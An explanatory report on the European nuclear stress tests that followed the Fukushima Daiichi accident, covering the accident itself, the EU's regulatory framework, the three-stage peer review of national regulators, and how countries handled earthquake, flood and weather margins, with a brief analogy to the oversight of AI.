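# The European nuclear stress tests after Fukushima as a peer review of national regulators

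## The Fukushima accident and who regulates nuclear safety in Europe

The European nuclear stress tests were a reassessment of nuclear power plants by seventeen countries in 2011 and 2012, in response to the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Each operator, the company that holds a plant's licence, assessed how well its plant would cope with extreme natural events and with the loss of power and cooling. Each national regulator, the public authority that licenses and inspects a country's plants, checked that work and wrote a national report. Experts from other countries then examined the reports in a peer review. Fourteen of the participants were EU member states with working reactors. The others were Lithuania, which was dismantling its plant at Ignalina, and two neighbours of the EU, Switzerland and Ukraine. According to the European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments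 ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), the EU had 132 reactors in operation when the exercise ended, and its member states took part voluntarily.

The stress tests officially assessed the plants, but the foreign experts were largely reviewing the regulators' work, so the tests also became a comparison of regulators.

### The accident

On 11 March 2011, at 14:46, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the east coast of Japan. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had six reactors. Units 1 to 3 were running at full power, and Units 4 to 6 were shut down for refuelling and maintenance. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published in 2015 by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, gives a detailed chronology of the following days.

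Sensors detected the shaking and automatically shut down the three running reactors. This stopped the chain reaction, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and most of the systems that remove that heat need electricity to run or to control them. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started. Up to this point, the plant had responded more or less as its designers intended.

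The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. It reached 4 or 5 metres, and the seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, held it back. A wave of 14 to 15 metres followed some ten minutes later. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that drew in seawater for cooling, which cut the plant off from its *ultimate heat sink*, the body of water or air that finally receives a plant's heat (here the Pacific). It also flooded the buildings that housed the diesel generators and their electrical connections. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power, a condition engineers call a *station blackout*.

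The designers had allowed for an eight-hour blackout, which was as long as the batteries would last. In Units 1, 2 and 4 the water also reached the batteries or their wiring, and they failed within about fifteen minutes. Staff in the control room for Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or water level in their reactors, and they had no written procedure for losing both AC and battery power. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6, on higher ground, kept running. Workers later ran a line from it to Unit 5, and neither reactor melted down.

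Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once. Unit 3 lost it about 35 hours after the blackout began, and Unit 2 on the third day. In each reactor the water boiled away, and the fuel overheated and melted. The last barrier was then the *containment*, the sealed structure around a reactor meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel fails. Steam and gas raised the pressure inside above safe limits, and the staff tried to relieve it by venting. At Unit 1 this took 14.5 hours from the order because people had to work valves by hand in high radiation. The staff vented Units 1 and 3 but not Unit 2, and all three containments eventually failed.

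The overheated cores had also given off hydrogen, which leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded in Unit 1 on 12 March, in Unit 3 on 14 March and in Unit 4 on 15 March. The explosions set back the rescue work. The one in Unit 1 damaged a seawater line and a temporary power supply that workers had connected only minutes earlier. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

Fukushima Daiichi was exposed because it had been designed for a much smaller tsunami than the one that struck it. Every nuclear plant has a *design basis*, the set of events, each of a stated severity, that it must be built to withstand. The original tsunami figure for Fukushima Daiichi was 3.1 metres, the height that a distant earthquake in Chile had produced at a nearby port in 1960. The designers relied on historical records, which showed no large earthquake off that stretch of coast. TEPCO revised the figure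 more than once, to 6.1 metres in 2009, and raised some pump motors as a result. Between 2007 and 2009 it also made a trial calculation that did not depend on local history alone, which gave a wave of around 15 metres, very close to the height of the actual tsunami. TEPCO asked a professional society of civil engineers to review the method but took no precautions in the meantime, and Japan's regulator did not demand that it act promptly.

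The shaking on 11 March also significantly exceeded the design basis, but the IAEA found no sign that it had notably damaged the safety equipment. Builders in Japan had been conservative about earthquakes and left a good *margin beyond the design basis*, meaning that an event could be much worse than planned for before anything vital failed. There was no comparable margin against flooding. The first wave did no harm. The second came over the wall, flooded the rooms containing the switchgear, and disabled all but one of the emergency generators, as well as the batteries in Units 1, 2 and 4. A *cliff edge* is a point at which a somewhat worse event produces a very much worse outcome. A plant can fully meet its design basis and still be close to a cliff edge, so checking compliance with the licence would not have been an adequate response to Fukushima.

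Nor was this a peculiarly Japanese problem. In 1999 a storm surge had flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France.

### Who could order what

In 2011, nuclear safety in the EU was a national matter, although the EU had some power to legislate on it. As Raetzke explains in *The European reaction to the Fukushima incident* (2013), each member state decides for itself whether to have nuclear power, and each has its own regulator, which makes and enforces rules, grants licences and supervises operators. The EU has no nuclear regulatory agency of its own. The operator bears the prime responsibility for the safety of its plant.

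On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake, the German government ordered the country's eight oldest nuclear plants off line for three months of safety checks. They never restarted. Raetzke reports that experts agreed the order had no real legal basis, and that a court found it illegal in 2013 in the case of the Biblis plant. So even a national government could exceed its powers by ordering a shutdown, and no one at European level could have issued such an order.

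The European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose laws to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. On nuclear matters it does so under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which provides for basic standards to protect workers and the public against radiation. The treaty does not explicitly mention reactor safety, and the reach of these standards was disputed. *The Nuclear Safety Framework in the European Union After Fukushima* (Dehousse and Verhoeven, 2014) describes a European Court of Justice ruling of December 2002 that the Community had no power to authorise the building or operation of a plant, but could legislate for a licensing system that the member states would have to apply. The Commission acknowledged this limit in 2012, when it reported the national regulators' conclusion that no plant in Europe needed to shut for technical reasons and added that it "is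 not empowered to make assessments of this nature".

Two networks connected the national regulators, and their names are easy to confuse:

| | ENSREG | WENRA |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group | Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association |
| Origin | The Commission created it in 2007 | The regulators formed it themselves, outside the EU |
| Members | Regulators of all 27 member states, with or without plants, and the Commission | Heads of the regulators of EU countries with plants, and of Switzerland |
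| Work | Advises the Commission | Writes shared reference levels for reactor safety |

Raetzke aptly calls WENRA a "club". Neither body could give orders to a member regulator, let alone an operator. What they agreed took effect in a country only if its regulator applied it.

The Commission had tried to change this in January 2003, a few weeks after the court's ruling, by proposing a directive with common safety standards for existing plants and a Community body of inspectors to check that countries met them. National authorities and the industry objected. The Commission amended the text in 2004, met more resistance, and made a new proposal in 2008. In the same years, the negotiators of the EU's Lisbon Treaty failed to bring Euratom into the Union's general framework. Dehousse and Verhoeven attribute this failure to divisions among the member states, some of which were hostile to nuclear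 energy while others favoured it but did not want the EU's ordinary lawmaking methods used in so sensitive a field.

In 2009 the Council unanimously adopted the Nuclear Safety Directive, which no longer included the common standards or the inspectors. Member states had to maintain a licensing system and a regulator able to suspend operation or revoke a licence, with some provisions on that regulator's independence. At least every ten years they had to assess their own framework and regulator and invite an international peer review. The directive described such reviews as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way of learning from one another, offering advice "rather than control or judgment". For technical standards, it referred to the reference levels that WENRA was already writing.

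The idea behind this predated the directive. Governments also decided against mandatory outside controls when they drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They relied on each state's enlightened self-interest, and on persuasion by its peers if it fell behind. Dehousse and Verhoeven think Fukushima showed the limits of that approach. This seems right for Japan, since no foreign peer had got the seawall raised. It does not settle whether more intensive peer review, with named plants and published reports, would work better, and Europe was about to try roughly that.

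### How the tests came about

The tests were named before their content was decided. On 13 March, while the accident was still unfolding, Austria's environment minister, Nikolaus Berlakovich, called for "a stress test of nuclear plants" modelled on the checks on banks after the 2008 financial crisis, as SBS's *Europe casts eye at nuclear safety* reported. Austria has no operating nuclear power plants, and Berlakovich wanted plants closed if they could not show they were secure. Two days later the EU's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, called ministers, operators and regulators to an emergency meeting in Brussels and announced afterwards that stress tests would cover all 143 reactors then in the EU.

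The term "nuclear stress test" had no clear meaning in 2011. Deutsche Welle's *Nuclear stress what?* (2011) quoted a Commission spokesperson who had a list of topics, such as floods, earthquakes and backup power, but no criteria. A senior inspector at the Finnish regulator did not know what the concept was, and the Czech power company CEZ called it a meaningless political phrase.

The term "stress test" came from banking, where supervisors work out whether a bank would still hold enough capital after an imagined slump. The European Banking Authority was running such a test between March and June 2011, and EBA (2011) described a capital threshold, a peer review, and results for each bank by name. The borrowed term therefore implied a pass mark. Oettinger warned that some plants might not pass. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, whose country had 58 reactors, went further at the end of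 the summit on 25 March. "If a reactor does not pass the test, it will be closed," he told reporters, according to Spillmann (2011), in *EU fixes post-Japan nuclear safety overhaul*. Sarkozy could promise this because France had the authority to close its own reactors.

Meanwhile, the regulators had taken up the phrase "stress tests". WENRA's members met in Helsinki on 22 and 23 March. In a history published by the French regulator ASN, its then chairman, André-Claude Lacoste, recalled that Oettinger "undoubtedly had no idea" what stress tests were, and that the regulators had better get ahead of events. Lacoste proposed a working group at the meeting. Its leader, Olivier Gupta, recalled starting that evening with a blank sheet of paper and the words "stress tests".

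Gupta set aside the question of how likely a tsunami like Japan's was in Europe, because the answer would have been reassuring but of little use. The group assumed that a plant had lost all electricity and all cooling and that its fuel was melting, as at Fukushima. It then asked how far each European plant was from that situation and how much time its staff would have to act. The answers to such questions are given in metres of water or hours of battery life, which do not readily translate into a pass or a fail. Much of the later disappointment with the stress tests came from this difference between what the politicians had announced and what the engineers set out to measure.

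Energy ministers had already met on 21 March and invited ENSREG "and other relevant bodies" to define the tests (Council of the European Union, 2011). In its 23 March statement, WENRA (2011) presented the task force as a response to the ministers' discussions and promised an "independent regulatory technical definition". These documents differ a little from the recollection of Gupta, who remembers that nobody had asked the regulators for anything. Still, the regulators had begun to write the definition before the heads of government made their own request.

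That request came from the European Council, the summit of EU leaders, on 24 and 25 March. The *European Council conclusions on nuclear situation in Japan* (2011) restate that member states choose their own energy sources, and call for a review of all EU plants through a "comprehensive and transparent risk and safety assessment". ENSREG and the Commission were to settle the scope, drawing on WENRA's expertise. "Independent national authorities" were to conduct the assessments, with peer review, and the results were to be public. The leaders also wanted similar tests in neighbouring countries. ENSREG and the Commission agreed the detailed specification in May.

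The national regulators drafted the terms of the stress tests, applied them in their own countries, and supplied most of the experts who judged the results. There was hardly an alternative in 2011, because the regulators had the knowledge and the legal powers, and the member states had rejected European inspectors a few years earlier. This arrangement means that the findings need careful reading, with a distinction between the condition of a plant, the rigor of its regulator (how much it demands, checks and enforces), and the regulator's independence from government and industry. Fukushima Daiichi withstood the shaking well, even though its regulator had not acted on an estimate of a 15-metre wave. A strict regulator may have inherited weak plants, and one free of political pressure may still demand little.

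How much did Europe's nuclear regulators differ in rigor, and how much of that difference could a voluntary peer review reveal? The answer also matters for artificial intelligence, because if an AI system caused a major accident, governments might want a similar review of the companies that build such systems and the public bodies that oversee them. In 2011, Europe already had national regulators that could license nuclear plants and shut them down, whereas the government institutes that test advanced AI models usually have no such power over the models or their makers.

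## How the three-stage review was designed and carried out

### What the operators had to assume

WENRA's working group had a draft ready within a month of the Helsinki meeting. *"Stress tests" specifications* (2011), dated 21 April, defined a stress test as a reassessment of how much margin each plant had against the kinds of events seen at Fukushima. The regulators chose three topics. The first was extreme natural events, meaning earthquakes, floods and very bad weather. The second was the loss of electrical power, the ultimate heat sink, or both. The third was severe accident management, which is what staff can still do once fuel is melting or about to melt.

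WENRA required operators to suppose that the plant's defences failed one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss", and that the measures for coping with those failures then failed in turn. Operators had to consider the loss of power and cooling regardless of its cause. By contrast, a conventional safety analysis often starts from an event, estimates its severity and likelihood, and works out whether the plant could cope. Analysts can then set aside a chain of failures as too improbable to matter.

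For a blackout, an operator assumed the loss of the grid, then also of the ordinary diesel generators, and then of any other backup source. It had to report how long the batteries would last and how long the site could go without external support before severe fuel damage became unavoidable. It also had to list the equipment that could restore power, how long it would take to connect, and whether competent staff would be available to connect it. Finally, it had to identify the cliff edges and the changes to equipment, procedures or organisation that would prevent them. The operator had to answer the same questions for a loss of cooling water.

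Fukushima Daiichi shows how this works, although nobody had put these questions to TEPCO before the accident. If the plant lost grid power, its diesel generators would start. If it lost those too, it would have eight hours of battery power. Once the batteries were flooded or flat, Unit 1 would have almost no time left. TEPCO would also have had to consider floods above its own figure of 6.1 metres and report which rooms the water reached first. The cliff edge was the point at which one wave could disable the generators, the switchgear and some of the batteries together. The site already had part of what was needed to move that edge, an air-cooled generator on higher ground at Unit 6. This analysis does not depend on how likely a 15-metre wave was.

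According to the European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012), the core of most reactor types in Europe would start to heat up about 1 to 10 hours into a blackout if the staff took no countermeasures. In some designs it could take only 30 to 40 minutes.

Operators had to assume that they would get no quick help from outside. Belgium's regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), adapted the specification for Belgian plants in May. FANC's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011) rule out deliveries of heavy equipment by road, rail or water for 72 hours, and of portable light equipment for the first 24. Operators had to describe the plant as it stood on 30 June 2011, in the least favourable operating state that the rules allowed. WENRA also wanted them to assume that every reactor and fuel store on a site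 was affected at the same time. FANC asked for this only where one event could reasonably be expected to affect several units.

The method was looser for earthquakes and floods. Operators had to state how severe an event could become before it severely damaged the fuel, but they could rely on "available information" and engineering judgement because a few months was too short for new studies. They had to label each supporting document as validated by the regulator during licensing, covered only by the operator's own quality assurance, or neither. An operator with no existing study could still comply with a rather vague answer.

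### The agreement of May 2011

WENRA proposed to give operators until 15 September and regulators about two months after that, in time for a meeting of EU leaders on 9 December. It expected "interactions between European regulators" but set out no procedure for a peer review, although the leaders had asked for one in March. ENSREG supplied the procedure, and according to ASN (2011), its main additions to WENRA's technical work concerned the timetable, the peer review and transparency. The plan to open regulators to outside examination therefore came from a body that included the Commission and the regulators of countries without nuclear plants.

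The dispute in May was mostly about terrorism. On 13 May, Agence Europe's *Stress tests* (2011) reported that ENSREG had failed to settle the criteria the day before, and described a power struggle in which countries with nuclear plants wanted to limit the tests. Eleven days later, Agence Europe's *Oettinger intransigent on stress tests* (2011) reported that the energy commissioner was still insisting that the tests cover terrorist attacks, cyber-attacks and plane crashes. ASN, however, says ENSREG reached agreement at its meeting of 12 and 13 May, but that the signing had to wait until the Commission "had rallied to the position of the Safety Regulators". Both accounts can be true if the regulators had largely agreed among themselves but Oettinger had not yet accepted their position.

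The solution was to treat the effects of an attack separately from its prevention. Operators already had to assume a blackout, whatever its cause, so the tests would cover some of the effects of a plane crash or bomb on a plant. The European Commission could therefore announce on 25 May, in *After Fukushima* (2011), tests that "embrace both natural and man made hazards". A separate group of member states took on the prevention of attacks.

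### The timetable and the first two stages

Most of the dates below come from ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012), which the Board in charge of the peer review wrote. The dates for the progress reports come from the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)784* (2011).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2011 | Latest date for the assessments to begin |
| 15 August | Operators' progress reports |
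| 15 September | Regulators' progress reports |
| 11 October | ENSREG agrees the detailed rules for peer review and transparency |
| 31 October | Operators' final reports |
| 7–8 December | Pilot of the peer review |
| 31 December | Regulators' final national reports |
| 1–20 January 2012 | Desk review |
| 5–17 February | Topical review in Luxembourg |
| 11–31 March | Visits to the 17 countries |
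| 26 April | ENSREG and the Commission endorse the results |

The specification fixed the questions, but each national regulator was responsible for the methods of investigation in its own country. The Dutch regulator used this freedom when it reviewed the progress report from EPZ, the operator of the single-reactor plant at Borssele. In that report, *Licensee Progress Report* (2011), dated 15 August, EPZ was confident that its final report would be on time and of high quality. According to the European Commission's *Technical Summary of the national progress reports* (2011), the regulator told EPZ that the progress report contained too little information and asked for more on the scenarios, methods and quality assurance.

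The regulator also objected that EPZ had analysed the reactor only with uranium fuel, which it was using on 30 June, the reference date in the European specification. EPZ already held a licence to use mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, and the regulator wanted the analysis to cover that too. This request went beyond what the European rules required, which is some evidence of rigor. At the same stage, Belgium's regulator found its operator's preparations appropriate and efficient. The progress reports alone don't show whether the Belgian operator was better prepared or its regulator was more easily satisfied.

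Operators had a clear interest in overstating their margins, since a plant with ample margins needs no expensive new equipment. Galbusera, Giannopoulos and Ward (2014) make this point in *Developing stress tests to improve the resilience of critical infrastructures* and regard the several layers of review as the cornerstone of the exercise. They were not wholly detached, because they worked at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which ran the peer review's secretariat. Their argument also applies to regulators. A regulator that reports a serious weakness in a plant may also be revealing that it overlooked or tolerated that weakness for years, which is a good reason to bring in reviewers from other countries for the third stage.

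### The peer review

The reviewers had to check that each national report followed the specification and that nobody had overlooked an important problem. They also had to identify strengths, weaknesses and useful improvements, but they were not told to grade the regulators. The Board later acknowledged that the specification had not consistently produced relevant information about regulatory oversight, and that it was hard to tell how regulators maintained their oversight of operating plants. Reviewers who wanted to know how strict a regulator was had to infer it largely from the regulator's account of its plants.

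The organisers first rehearsed the review on a sample national report, made up of draft reports that the UK, Germany and Finland had each volunteered on one of the three topics. Over two days in Luxembourg, the participants tried out every later phase of the review on this sample. They found several things to adjust and concluded that the timetable was very ambitious but achievable.

In the desk review, at least three experts read each national report and sent in written questions, more than 2,000 in all. The secretariat grouped these and passed them to the countries concerned. The experts then met in Luxembourg for two weeks, in three teams of about 23, one for each topic. Each day, specialists from three countries presented their reports to the teams in parallel, answered the written questions and took new ones. Each team discussed what it had heard until it reached a consensus.

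Reviewing by topic before country made comparison easier. Within a fortnight, the natural hazards team heard from the people responsible in 17 countries how they had chosen their design-basis flood, so it would very likely have noticed if one country had done much less than its neighbours. The organisers then regrouped the findings by country in draft reports that listed unanswered questions.

Six teams of eight reviewers took these drafts to the 17 countries in March. They spent three or four days in each, including a visit to one plant of their choice. The regulator under review had to give them access to staff, facilities and all necessary information, subject to security clearance. It could comment on the country report, but the review team made the final decision on the text.

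The Board drew on the 17 country reports to write its overall report, which ENSREG and the Commission endorsed on 26 April. Every EU regulator had a seat in ENSREG, so 15 of the 17 regulators under review belonged to a body that endorsed the findings.

### Who reviewed whom

The Board's eight members were seven senior regulators from EU countries and one senior manager from the Commission. Philippe Jamet of France chaired the Board, and Spain provided the deputy. A Czech project manager coordinated the work, and the leaders of the three topical teams came from the UK, Sweden and Slovakia. Austria's member represented the countries without nuclear power. The other six regulators came from countries whose own reports were under review.

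Each EU member state, Switzerland, Ukraine and the Commission could nominate one expert per topic. The nominating party decided what qualifications its experts needed. Most were experienced regulators, and the rest included scientists and consultants chosen by regulators. *The European stress tests, peer review and follow-up actions* (Jamet, 2012) lists Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland as participants without nuclear plants. Canada, Croatia, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the IAEA sent observers.

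The documents give different figures for the number of reviewers. The Board counted "over 70", from 24 European countries. A day later ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012) put the number at 80, and ASN's *Approval of the report on the results of stress tests* (2012) put it at more than 80. In October the European Commission reported around 90 experts at the Luxembourg meetings. The figures may differ partly because some include observers and Commission staff.

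The main rule on conflicts of interest was that nobody reviewed their own country. In the topical teams, members stood aside when their country's report came up, and the secretariat could not assign anyone to a team visiting their home country. Under the May 2011 plan, each team would have had seven people, including two permanent members to keep judgments consistent across countries. The final teams had eight: two reviewers from each topical team, a leader and a rapporteur. The Commission supplied the rapporteur and one other member of every team.

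The reviewed countries had some influence over who reviewed them. The secretariat proposed each team, and both the Board and the country to be visited had to confirm it. A country could have legitimate reasons to reject a team, for instance where plant visits required security clearance. The organisers also took account of which countries each member state preferred to review. These rules kept reviewers away from their own plants, but they did not address the milder conflict of interest that arises when reviewers examine a regulator whose staff may also be examining theirs. It is hard to know whether this softened any judgments.

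Participation was voluntary, and the review produced recommendations. WENRA had written in April that it "remains a national responsibility to take any appropriate measures", and FANC kept the sentence in May. The Board thought that the known measures to protect reactor containments needed urgent implementation, but it therefore presented this as a finding "that national regulators should consider".

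Jamet put the total effort at about 500 person-years. The Board called the peer review an exceptional exercise that Europe could not repeat often.

### What the public could read

ENSREG had adopted general principles on openness in February 2011, a month before the accident, and it applied them to the stress tests. Every regulator except Ukraine's published its progress report in the autumn. The final national reports all appeared in English, and most also in the national language. The foreign reviewers' 17 country reports were published with the Board's report.

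ENSREG only recommended that operators publish their reports, unless this would harm security or another interest protected by law. Many did so, and by October 2012, according to the Commission, all the operators' reports were on ENSREG's website.

Members of the public could post questions for the reviewers in the first three weeks of January 2012 and attend a meeting in Brussels on 17 January. A second meeting followed on 8 May. Many people asked about plane crashes and about emergency planning outside the plants, but the reviewers' mandate covered neither. Some doubted the review's independence. The Board passed comments on particular reactors to the national regulator concerned, and said the January meeting had influenced the structure of its final report.

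Publishing whole series of documents probably mattered more. ENSREG lists ten for Finland, from the progress report of September 2011 to a final report of March 2021. Such a series lets an outsider compare what a regulator wrote before the foreign reviewers arrived with what the reviewers concluded, and then see what the regulator promised and when it considered the work finished.

### The security track

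The governments handled the prevention of attacks quite differently from safety. The safety regulator was specifically responsible for the security of nuclear plants in only a few EU countries, and the task was often spread over several bodies. The secretariat of the Council of the European Union noted in *A comprehensive risk and safety assessment (stress tests) of nuclear plants* (2012) that ENSREG did not consider itself competent to deal with security. On 21 July 2011, seven weeks after the safety assessments began, the member states set up an Ad Hoc Group on Nuclear Security within the Council.

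According to the Council of the European Union's *Report of the Ad hoc Group on Nuclear Security* (2012), the group sent a classified questionnaire to governments in September and drew up 32 good practices from the replies. In the first half of 2012 it discussed five themes, including computer security and deliberate plane crashes, and ten member states gave presentations. Its mandate was to look at methods for evaluating and protecting plants. It did not examine any particular plant or discuss any country's special characteristics, and it stressed that the good practices did not reflect an assessment of existing national arrangements. Its final report contains no classified information.

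The safety and security tracks had little contact. Each side was supposed to inform the other of recommendations related to security, but the group found that coordination was of limited value when one side examined specific plants and the other discussed general methods. The safety results also came out only a month before the group finished its own report. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia partly filled the gap by extending their national stress tests to aircraft crashes. FANC also added terrorist attacks to the Belgian specification, citing a "political view" that such events could also disable safety systems.

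Galbusera and colleagues concluded that the security track was a review of common methods and practices, "not really a stress test." Operators did not have to report how long their plants would withstand an attack, and foreign experts did not question national authorities about their answers. All the evidence for comparing regulators therefore comes from the safety track.

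## What the national reports showed about earthquakes, floods and weather

The national reports on natural hazards are the clearest evidence that Europe's regulators differed in rigor. All 17 countries had the same written task but completed it to very different degrees. For earthquakes and floods, each operator had to state the plant's design basis, explain how its engineers had chosen it, and show that the plant complied. Operators also had to estimate the margin beyond the design basis and look for improvements. ENSREG's peer review Board found that most countries had covered the design basis well, but their work on margins and improvements varied so much that the Board could draw few general conclusions from it.

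### Sound design bases and patchy margins

The reviewers judged every design basis against good practice among IAEA members, which is to design for events with a return period of 10,000 years. A *return period* is the average time between events of a given severity, so in any one year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood at least as high as the 10,000-year flood. For earthquakes, there was also a minimum. IAEA guidance recommends designing for a peak ground acceleration of at least 0.1 g, even where local studies point to less. Peak ground acceleration is a measure of shaking, and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

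Most countries met this standard for earthquakes and floods, according to ENSREG, and a few used a stricter return period of 100,000 years. Apart from minor deviations, the Board saw no sign that any plant had breached its licence. The country visits were too short, the Board admitted, for reviewers to get much sense of compliance, so this finding rests largely on the regulators' own checks.

The Board expected operators to suppose that floodwater rose in steps above the design level, and to report what failed and what might prevent it. Only a few countries did this. Many argued that such a flood was too improbable to need examining, although arguments of that kind were supposed to be set aside in the stress tests. Even so, many of these countries proposed improvements, such as raising the openings into protected rooms or adding temporary barriers. The Board concluded that the exercise was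 practicable and "can easily provide valuable insight".

Engineers already had two well-established methods for assessing how well a plant would withstand an earthquake. Both use the *fragility* of each component, which is the chance that it fails at a given strength of shaking. In a seismic margin assessment, engineers choose an earthquake stronger than the design basis and check whether the equipment needed for a safe shutdown would very probably survive it. In a seismic probabilistic safety analysis, they combine the fragilities with estimates of how often each strength of shaking occurs to calculate the yearly chance of fuel damage. Nearly half the countries used neither method and instead cited generic margins, the general expectation that a conservatively built plant can withstand stronger shaking than it was designed for.

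That expectation is reasonable, and the earthquake itself did no notable damage to the safety equipment at Fukushima Daiichi. But a general claim about margins does not help an operator find the component that would fail first, and it would not have revealed a weakness that the French operator EDF reported in November 2012. Some electrical cabinets might topple in an earthquake and damage others, including some that staff would need to monitor a reactor afterwards (French Nuclear Safety Authority, 2012).

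About half of the 17 countries appear to have had no quantified seismic margin, though the counts in the Board's report differ slightly. In one chapter, "nearly half" the countries had neither kind of seismic analysis, while in another, a majority had made only a general claim that margins existed.

Of the three hazards, countries handled extreme weather worst. The design basis was unclear, and some countries relied on recent records, which the Board considered less demanding than good practice. The European Commission found that the weather values for Belgian plants came mainly from historical data, with a return period of about 100 years. Reviewers asked Spain to use consistent return periods for heavy rain and extreme temperatures across its sites.

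Combinations of events were a particular weakness. Reviewers suggested that Sweden study high sea levels combined with swell, strong wind and organic material, which can clog a cooling-water intake. They asked Finland to check whether its drainage would work when the sea level was high. At Dukovany in the Czech Republic, they found that the cooling towers could not adequately withstand strong winds or earthquakes, so the plant needed another way to remove heat.

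### What a return period means over a plant's life

A nuclear plant may run for 40 years or more, and over 40 years the chance of at least one flood larger than the 400-year flood is about 10%. In general, if the chance of exceeding a given flood level in any year is 1/T, the chance of exceeding it at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n, assuming that the years are independent and the climate does not change.

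| Return period | Chance in one year | Chance over 40 years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 33% | Weather values at Belgian plants |
| 400 years | 0.25% | 9.5% | Flood protection at Tihange, Belgium |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 3.9% | Starting point for French design floods; Romania's design earthquake |
| 4,000 years | 0.025% | 1.0% | Legal standard for the dykes at Borssele, the Netherlands |
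| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.4% | The reviewers' yardstick |

A flood that exceeds a site's protection is more likely to happen somewhere in Europe than at any one site. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2012) counts 58 nuclear sites in the EU. If floods struck each site independently, and each had protection to exactly the 10,000-year level, the chance that at least one would see a larger flood within 40 years would be about 21%. With protection to the 1,000-year level, it would be about 90%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because real floods can hit several sites on one river or coast together, and many sites have more protection than their nominal figure.

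Over a large enough fleet and a long enough time, some plant will probably face an event that its designers did not plan for. Whether a flood above the design basis causes an accident depends on the plant's margin, so the incomplete work on margins mattered even in countries with a sound design basis.

### France and the 10,000-year flood

France had by far the most reactors of any participating country, and its regulator openly disagreed with the benchmark. French engineers mainly set the design basis *deterministically*, which means they take the most severe event over a given period, usually 100 or 1,000 years, and add a large conventional margin without calculating how likely the result is. The European Commission found that only three French plants, Saint-Alban, Flamanville and Civaux, had used a probabilistic assessment of the earthquake hazard, which estimates how often each strength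 of shaking will occur. The reviewers recommended introducing such assessments for new reactors and for future reviews of existing ones.

*Complementary safety assessments*, the French national report from ASNR (ASN's successor), gives the rules for floods. Operators recalculate the design water level at periodic safety reviews and after unusual events such as the 1999 flood at Le Blayais. For a river site, they calculate the level produced by the flow of a 1,000-year flood plus 15%. They also calculate the level if the most dangerous dam upstream collapsed during the highest known flood, or during a 100-year flood if that is higher. The design level is the higher result. On the coast, they add a 1,000-year storm surge to the highest calculated tide.

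The French design flood is rarer than a 1,000-year flood because a 1,000-year surge will seldom coincide with the highest tide, but it is much harder to say how much rarer. ASN and its technical adviser, the Institute of Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), told the reviewers that nobody could calculate a 10,000-year flood with enough confidence, except in small river basins of up to about 1,000 square kilometres.

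This objection is serious because engineers usually have only a century or two of river measurements, and small changes in the statistical method can shift a 10,000-year estimate a great deal. But other European regulators accepted such estimates, and France's own method also extrapolates, though only to 1,000 years. The reviewers recommended comparing the French approach with those of other countries, which was a sensible way to check whether France's added margins were large enough.

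In December 2012, the French Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) replied that its methods led to "a very demanding level of safety". It pointed out that French plants already met the 0.1 g minimum and that its engineers rarely if ever used methods that reduce the calculated effect of an earthquake on structures. It also announced a new flood guide covering 11 kinds of flood hazard, with margins and combinations of hazards meant to keep the chance of a higher flood to 1 in 10,000 a year. ASN thus accepted the 10,000-year figure as a target but still doubted that anyone could calculate the corresponding water level directly.

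The reviewers had asked for a comparison on rainfall. ASN said it would examine the conclusions of a WENRA group working on natural hazards, but it did not promise any comparison of its own. On earthquakes, it asked EDF to add probabilistic methods at forthcoming safety reviews, beginning with an experimental study at Saint-Alban. In a later report on French plants, Austria's Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) wrote that the deterministic method for setting the design earthquake was no longer state of the art, and that French hazard rules did not fully match WENRA's reference levels. Austria's government has long opposed nuclear power, but on the design earthquake its agency was repeating what the peer reviewers had recommended in 2012.

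ASN also said its margin studies were incomplete because it had put modifications that would "effectively improve the safety of the facilities" ahead of detailed studies, which could follow later. It ordered EDF to present plans by the end of 2013 for stronger protection against floods beyond the design basis, including those caused by extreme rain and burst equipment on the site, and to finish the work by the end of 2017. A regulator can thus do poorly on the analysis the reviewers wanted and still demand a good deal of its operator, but without the studies it is harder to know whether the operator is strengthening the right things.

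### Belgium, the Netherlands and Romania

At Tihange, on the river Meuse in Belgium, the plant was designed to withstand only floods with a return period of up to 400 years. The European Commission reported that a 10,000-year flood would become the new design basis, with protective measures to match. It described the margins against a flood of that size as relatively low and urged the Belgian regulator to focus on making the improvements. The regulator and the operator accepted the higher standard, leaving open only how quickly they would meet it.

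The single reactor at Borssele depends on the sea dykes of Zeeland, part of a public network that protects the whole province. Dutch law required protection against a 4,000-year flood, and the authorities still had to strengthen the network to comply. The Dutch said the reinforced dykes would have extra margin and should also hold against a 10,000-year flood. The reviewers were not quite satisfied and recommended checking the approach thoroughly against new IAEA guidance. The nuclear regulator can tell the operator to make the buildings more watertight, but raising a public dyke involves other authorities.

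Romania's Cernavodă plant was designed for an earthquake with a return period of about 1,000 years, which met the minimum in international standards but fell short of current European practice. Its engineers had also assessed the equipment needed for a safe shutdown against a stronger earthquake of 0.33 g, and then used a screening level of 0.4 g, which corresponds to a return period of about 20,000 years. Romania could therefore quantify its seismic margin, while nearly half the participating countries could not.

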